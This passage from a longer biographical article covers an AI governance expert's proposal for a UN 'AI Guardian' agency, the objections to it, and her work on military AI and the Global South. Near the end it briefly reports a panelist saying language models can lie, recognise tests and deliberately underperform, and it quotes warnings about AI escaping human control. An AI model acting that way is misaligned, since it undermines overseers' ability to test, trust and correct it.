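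Governments also tend to regulate civilian AI and leave out military uses, or promise to deal with them later. Viveros calls this separation "illusory and a pragmatic impossibility", because the same technology serves both purposes. Software that recognises vehicles for a traffic authority can also do so for a missile. If rules cover only one use, an armed group can adapt a civilian system.

This is her best argument for a body with a broad mandate. The UN has continued to treat military AI in a separate process from the one that produced the panel and the dialogue. In December 2024, as part of that separate process, the General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in the military domain, drafted by the Netherlands and South Korea.

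The Guardian would help states agree on red lines and common standards, and help poorer countries apply them. It would then check compliance, receive reports of incidents, watch for early signs of danger and coordinate the response to an emergency. Viveros also wants binding rules that require developers to make AI safe by design, and import and export controls to keep unsafe models away from governments and armed groups.

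She proposes borrowing different functions from five institutions rather than copying any one of them. The five include the OPCW, which her profiles list among her former workplaces. The Advisory Body discussed the same five in its final report, with more reservations.

| Institution | What Viveros would borrow | The Advisory Body's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | A way to build agreement on the science | A useful model, though its process has had challenges |
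| International Civil Aviation Organization and International Maritime Organization | Common norms and standards | Imperfect, because civilian and military transport are easy to separate and general-purpose AI is not |
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Preventing dangerous uses without blocking useful ones | Limited, because nuclear weapons are expensive and hard to hide, and AI weapons may be neither |
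| OPCW | The same two aims, applied to chemicals | A precedent for limiting a technology with civilian and military uses |

Aviation and maritime agencies work partly because they can separate civilian from military activity. If civilian and military AI are as inseparable as Viveros Álvarez says, these agencies are a poor guide to enforcement. They are more useful as a model for writing standards, and she uses them only for that.

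### What the Advisory Body decided about an agency

The UN Advisory Body considered recommending an AI agency but decided against it for the time being. Its members wrote that the case for an agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce "has not been made thus far", and that governments had little interest in an expensive new organisation. They proposed a small office instead, because they limited themselves to what the UN could realistically achieve within a year.

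The members left open the possibility that states would need a stronger institution if the risks became more serious. They suggested some thresholds: the prospect of AI systems that nobody can control or contain, systems that nobody can trace to a person, company or state, or signs of superintelligence. A future agency could set safety standards, monitor systems that threaten peace, investigate incidents and verify that states meet their obligations.

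Viveros gives the Guardian nearly the same functions. Her closing list, which runs from monitoring and verification to remedies for harm and emergency response, closely follows a passage in the report's summary about what AI might one day require. She therefore disagrees with the report mainly about timing, since she considers these functions urgent and the group thought they might be needed later.

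The report partly supports her position. The body's members warned that because AI systems are fast and opaque, waiting for a threat to appear might leave it too late to respond. A treaty organisation takes years to negotiate and staff, so if governments started planning an agency only after one of the thresholds was crossed, it would probably not be ready for the emergency it was meant for. But the members wanted to deal with this through continuous scientific assessment, and Viveros does not explain why that would not be enough as a first step.

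### Objections to the proposal

Artigas, the body's co-chair, argued against a new agency about two weeks before Viveros's article appeared. Emma Burleigh (2024) reports in *This United Nations AI official explains why she doesn't want an international...* that Artigas thought existing institutions could do the work. Artigas said that the Geneva Conventions already apply to AI in war and that the World Intellectual Property Organization already deals with intellectual property. She added that a new agency would require a huge reorganisation.

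Viveros would answer that scattered institutions are the problem. Artigas is right that many rules exist, but the Geneva Conventions have no inspectors who could examine a targeting system. The objection about cost and disruption is harder for Viveros to answer, and her article contains no budget or plan for merging the Guardian with existing agencies.

Powerful countries may also refuse to accept it. Fox News' *UN tech chief discusses AI advisory group, possible watchdog agency* reports that Gill said governments would have to align their policies and interests before any agency could form. They have not done so. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to take central control of AI. China has been friendlier to new institutions and proposed a world AI cooperation organisation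 in July 2025, but cooperation is a much smaller commitment than letting foreign inspectors into its laboratories.

When a state breaks its nuclear commitments, for example, the IAEA can report it to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions. But either the United States or China can veto sanctions. A Guardian that relied on the Council would be weakest against the two countries with the most advanced AI.

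In her article, Viveros relies on the UN's legitimacy. All 193 member states have a voice there, and she hopes this will build trust between political rivals. In the Carnegie Council interview, Kevin Maloney suggested that the United States and China were undermining the multilateral system. She replied that Global South countries should unite to push back. Uniting might give them more influence in negotiations, but her reply does not explain how an agency could inspect a great power that refuses to join.

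Verification would be difficult even if every country joined. Viveros wants "verifiable requirements" for safe AI but gives no method for verifying them. An OPCW inspector can measure a stockpile, take samples and watch its destruction, but an AI model is a file that its owner can copy in minutes. A developer could show inspectors one version and use another, and inspectors could not tell from a model whether a hospital or an air force was running it. Viveros points out that armed groups can already get capable models from open sources, and no agency could recall those copies.

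Hardware is easier to check. Training the largest models takes big data centres full of specialised chips, and these are concentrated in a few countries. The UN Advisory Body found that none of the top 100 computing clusters able to train large models was in the developing world. Inspectors could count chips and monitor large training runs, which would give a Guardian a realistic way to watch the most powerful new systems. These checks would be much less useful against the small models that can run on a drone.

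## Consultancy, foundation and commission work since 2024

Since about the time she left the Supreme Court, Viveros has worked mainly through her own organisations. She runs a consultancy, IQuilibriumAI, and a non-profit, the HumAIne Foundation, and has started an online network, the Global South Synergies and Resilience Platform. She uses "Global South" to mean the poorer and less industrialised countries, which she says have over 80% of the world's people. She was also a commissioner of GC REAIM until it finished its work in September 2025. That role is much better documented than anything she founded.

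### The consultancy, the foundation and the platform

IQuilibriumAI advises on AI in peace and security, humanitarian work, environmental protection and the rule of law. The firm probably dates from late 2024, because it is missing from Viveros's November biography on Opinio Juris but appears on the OECD's speaker page from December.

She told Ula Rutkowska of Apolitical, a network for public servants, that the firm tailors its work to clients "with great confidentiality". The firm appears to have no public list of clients or projects, so outsiders cannot tell how much work it does or how good its advice is. Such secrecy is normal in security consulting.

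Viveros is president of the foundation, which works on the same problems for people who cannot afford the firm's fees. On a charity donation site, the HumAIne Foundation describes itself as an international non-profit, led by the Global South, that combines humanitarian action with new technology. It promises to design projects with the communities that will use them and to respect their final decisions. It also promises that 60% of its work will benefit women and girls. Donations would fund training and employment programmes, among other things, and help bring the platform to more remote communities.

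All this is a plan for future donors. The description contains no founding date, budget, finished project or method for measuring the 60%, which could refer to people helped, money spent or projects.

The platform is a free network for students, researchers, start-ups and entrepreneurs. Someone who has solved a local problem could share the solution with people who have the same problem in another country. Viveros has in mind people who taught themselves the technology and never went to a famous university. In June 2025 she told the Carnegie Council that she was still building the platform and saw people "hungry for engagement", but she gave no membership figures and no example of a solution that had spread this way.

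The foundation and the platform probably became public between late 2024 and that interview. Viveros's HCSS profile, which dates from November 2024 or later, mentions the consultancy but not the foundation or the platform. Her ICRAC profile, which also lists a publication from March 2025, mentions all three.

### GC REAIM and its report

The Government of the Netherlands (2023) announced the commission at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which it hosted in The Hague in February 2023. It wanted the commission to clarify how to define military AI, how to develop and deploy it responsibly, and what governing it would require. HCSS served as the secretariat. Byung-se Yun, a former South Korean foreign minister, chaired the commission. Its 17 other members included the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh and the former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz.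 The commission first met in Washington in July 2024 and later in East Asia, South Africa, the United Arab Emirates and The Hague.

According to her ICRAC profile, Viveros was "Lead for the Broader Peace and Security Risks and Responses". The acknowledgements in GC REAIM's final report, *Responsible by Design* (2025), do not use that title, but they support the claim that she had a leading role. They list her among the five members of the drafting committee and among eight commissioners who facilitated or co-facilitated workstreams, without specifying who handled which subject. She was one of only four people in both groups, all of whom are credited with "a central role in shaping the report's structure and content". This is much better evidence of her influence than exists for the UN Advisory Body's report.

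The commissioners also cite her publications in their footnotes, including a 2023 book chapter on autonomous weapons and the use of force, which they cite when discussing peace and security. That discussion starts from the UN Charter. A state may use force against another only in self-defence, with the Security Council's authorisation or, in some cases, with the other government's consent. The commissioners hold that these limits apply in full whatever technology a state uses, including AI. The limits govern whether a state may use force at all, whereas Viveros's articles on swarms and targeting mostly concern how armies fight.

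The commissioners made five core recommendations:

1. Base military AI on ethical principles and international law, and spell out which uses are unlawful.
2. Agree, in legally binding form, that humans will keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons.
3. Adopt national policies that keep humans responsible from a system's design to its retirement, with training and rigorous testing.
4. Establish a permanent dialogue among governments, armed forces, industry and civil society, starting from a yearly REAIM meeting and perhaps moving to the UN.
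5. Create a central network of experts to help countries build up their own knowledge.

The nuclear recommendation is the strictest, but it is inconsistent. It starts with a call for a binding agreement, then allows national policy declarations instead, which governments can usually withdraw at any time. The commissioners note that several nuclear powers already have such policies, so the weaker version might change little.

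None of the five proposals would create an inspectorate. Ten months earlier, Viveros had called for an "AI Guardian" with enforcement powers, but the commission settled for a forum and a network, much as the UN Advisory Body had. The commissioners took sole responsibility for the report's conclusions, so she presumably accepted the compromise, at least as a first step.

The commission also took a more selective view than Viveros of the overlap between civilian and military AI. The commissioners agree that the technology blurs the line, but they ranked military uses by how far each differs from civilian practice, whether it involves safety-critical systems, how much it depends on machine learning, and whether a failure could spread to other systems. Command and communications, intelligence, weapons, and cyber operations were the highest priorities. Medicine and logistics ranked lower, largely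 because they resemble civilian work. This ranking is hard to reconcile with Viveros's claim that separating the two domains is practically impossible, but it is more useful to a defence ministry that has to decide where to start.

The commission's views on AI decision support are closer to hers. The report cites her ICRC post when it divides these systems into those that describe a situation, those that predict what will happen, and those that recommend what to do. This division helps narrow her objection, because most of the dangers she described in 2024 come from software that labels people as targets or recommends strikes. They apply much less to a program that only organises reports for a commander.

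The commission published its report on 24 September 2025 and presented it to diplomats in New York on 16 October, according to *Responsible by Design* (2025), an event page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). The text of the 2026 REAIM summit, available from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, takes note of the report, which in diplomatic language means acknowledging it without endorsing it. The text highlights the report's central idea, "responsibility by design", or building legal and ethical compliance into a system from the earliest stage of development.

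### Advisory posts

Viveros's other posts are advisory. The OECD's expert profile lists her in two groups, one on AI incidents and one on AI risk and accountability. She covers AI and cyberthreats on the advisory board of the CyberPeace Institute, a Geneva non-profit that helps vulnerable organisations resist cyberattacks. She is also an expert for the AI safety programme of what ICRAC calls the "Internet Conference", presumably the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in Beijing. She is a member of ICRAC but not an employee.

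Her profiles don't mention pay for these roles. The OECD's site confirms her membership in its expert groups, while the information about her CyberPeace and Internet Conference posts comes from her profiles.

### The case for including the Global South

In *The prerequisite for AI global governance*, Viveros Álvarez argues that global rules for AI cannot be legitimate unless the Global South has a meaningful part in making them. HSTalks, an online library of business lectures and articles, lists the abstract without a journal title or date. Her biography there mentions an award from 2025, so the article appeared that year or later.

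Her moral reason is that a few governments and companies control AI, while billions of people who live with its effects have no say in how it develops. Her practical reason is that the technology crosses borders, so rules that cover only some countries will not work. At a panel in November 2025, she warned that developers can go wherever the rules suit them best.

Her practical reason is not enough to support her conclusion. It shows that rules should have few gaps, but the most damaging gaps would be the countries that build the most powerful systems. Vanuatu's absence would make a treaty somewhat less legitimate, but without the United States or China it would fail to cover most of what it was meant to govern. The moral reason is stronger because it does not depend on a country's capacity to build AI. People can reasonably demand a say over a technology that may take their jobs or select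 targets in their cities.

To support her case in the Carnegie Council interview, she said that 2.6 billion people, a third of the world's population, lack a steady internet connection, and that 750 million, about a tenth, have no electricity. Both numbers were close to official estimates. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications, estimated that 2.6 billion people were offline in 2024 and 2.2 billion in 2025. The International Energy Agency estimated that about 750 million people had no electricity in 2023. The internet figure counts only people who do not go online at all, so the number without a steady connection must be higher than she said.

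Poor countries are also harmed by AI that they do not use. Viveros said that they depend on foreign technology and that mining for the minerals in AI hardware fuels armed conflicts. She called the resulting hardware "blood chips", after the "blood diamonds" that have paid for wars. She also mentioned the water that AI consumes, and said that training models on data that leave out many of the Global South's languages and cultures makes bias worse.

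Of these complaints, the one about data is the easiest to support, since a model trained mostly on text in a few rich countries' languages will usually work less well in other languages. The one about minerals needs more evidence than she gave, as she named no particular mine or war. Armed groups in eastern Congo profited from minerals used in electronics long before the AI boom, so it is unclear how much AI demand has added to the violence.

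In the interview, she proposed supporting communities directly, "not depending on governments and not depending on shifting priorities". She thinks that conventional aid is a handout that leaves people without ownership of what they receive. If communities met their basic needs with technology they controlled, they could move on to other innovation. She added that investment in the South would benefit the world economy because more people would take part in it.

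Community projects can do a lot with cheap software, but power grids and data centres usually need a government or a large company. Viveros's platform also depends on this infrastructure, because the offline people in her figures cannot join an online network. The foundation says it also works on site, which would help, though on a much smaller scale. Governments also hold the seats at the UN, so a movement that avoids them gives up the most direct route to the influence she wants for the South. The article's abstract calls for top-down and bottom-up efforts together, which is a more defensible position.

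Viveros connects this work with her older subject, war. She told Rutkowska that using AI to address structural inequality "will naturally reduce the incidence of conflict", reasoning that conflict comes from weak institutions and the absence of law. That may explain many civil wars, but not wars between states with strong institutions. She offered no evidence that an AI project had ever prevented fighting.

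### Present problems and speculative futures

In June 2025, Kevin Maloney also asked her about longtermism, the view that protecting the far future is one of the most important moral tasks. Viveros replied that everyone was living in "tomorrow world" while today's problems went unsolved and would only get worse. Imagined futures might or might not happen, she said, but many people in the Global South might not live to see them.

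When Maloney compared AI executives to snake oil salesmen promising a sunny future, Viveros disagreed and said they were "promising apocalypse and destruction in order to fuel the arms race". She argued that fear allowed them to spend money on AI that could have gone to improving people's lives. She also said that if AI did cure cancer, the cure would go to people who could travel to Europe or the United States.

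She developed this view on 19 November 2025 at a panel on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly an educated adult's range of mental abilities. The other speakers included Michael Breen of Anthropic and Trisha Ray of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. According to the transcript, Carnegie Council's *Geopolitics in an Era of AGI* (2025), Viveros complained that one camp talked only about AI's benefits and another only about human extinction. She wanted attention for "day-to-day risks", such as weapons, disinformation, hijacked systems and misalignment, where an AI system fails to pursue the goals its developers intended. She called AI "just a tool" and said humans were still in charge. She thought a debate about AGI was "tone-deaf" if it ignored places without electricity.

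Viveros Álvarez had sounded much more alarmed a year earlier, in her November 2024 article on the UN. She warned of "overall control escaping from humans" and wrote that flaws such as misalignment, bias and unpredictability "could lead to catastrophic and existential risks for humanity".

The two positions are partly compatible. In 2024 she traced the catastrophic risks to defects in existing systems, and in 2025 she still wanted binding global rules to deal with those defects. It is also consistent to hold that humans are in charge now but could lose control later. But she changed her emphasis, and her later division between everyday and existential risks is hard to maintain, because misalignment, which she lists as an everyday risk, is also the main reason many researchers fear that advanced AI could escape human control.

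Her point about electricity is weaker still. It shows that people without power have more urgent concerns than AGI and should have a voice in deciding what to do about it, but not that AGI would not harm them. Viveros herself argues that AI already harms people who never use it, through mining and lost jobs, and a more powerful technology could do the same on a larger scale.

At the panel she proposed legal and technical red lines. The legal ones would ban some uses and regulate the rest, and the technical ones would be built into a system so that it could not, for example, decide to kill. Nobody yet knows how to make technical red lines reliable. Earlier in the discussion, Ray had pointed out that language models can lie, recognise when someone is testing them and deliberately underperform. Tests may therefore fail to show whether a built-in prohibition works. Viveros also expected the talks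 on autonomous weapons to move from Geneva to the UN General Assembly.

Later events have complicated her account of why companies talk about catastrophe. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for AI development to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the call, as Axios reported. They would have had little reason to do so if warnings of disaster served only to speed up the race. A cynic could answer that the call commits them to nothing until somebody slows down, and that rules written with the leading companies' help may hold back their competitors. Viveros's suspicion was easier to defend when she made her remark, more than a year before the call, because such warnings then mostly came with requests for more money and computing power.
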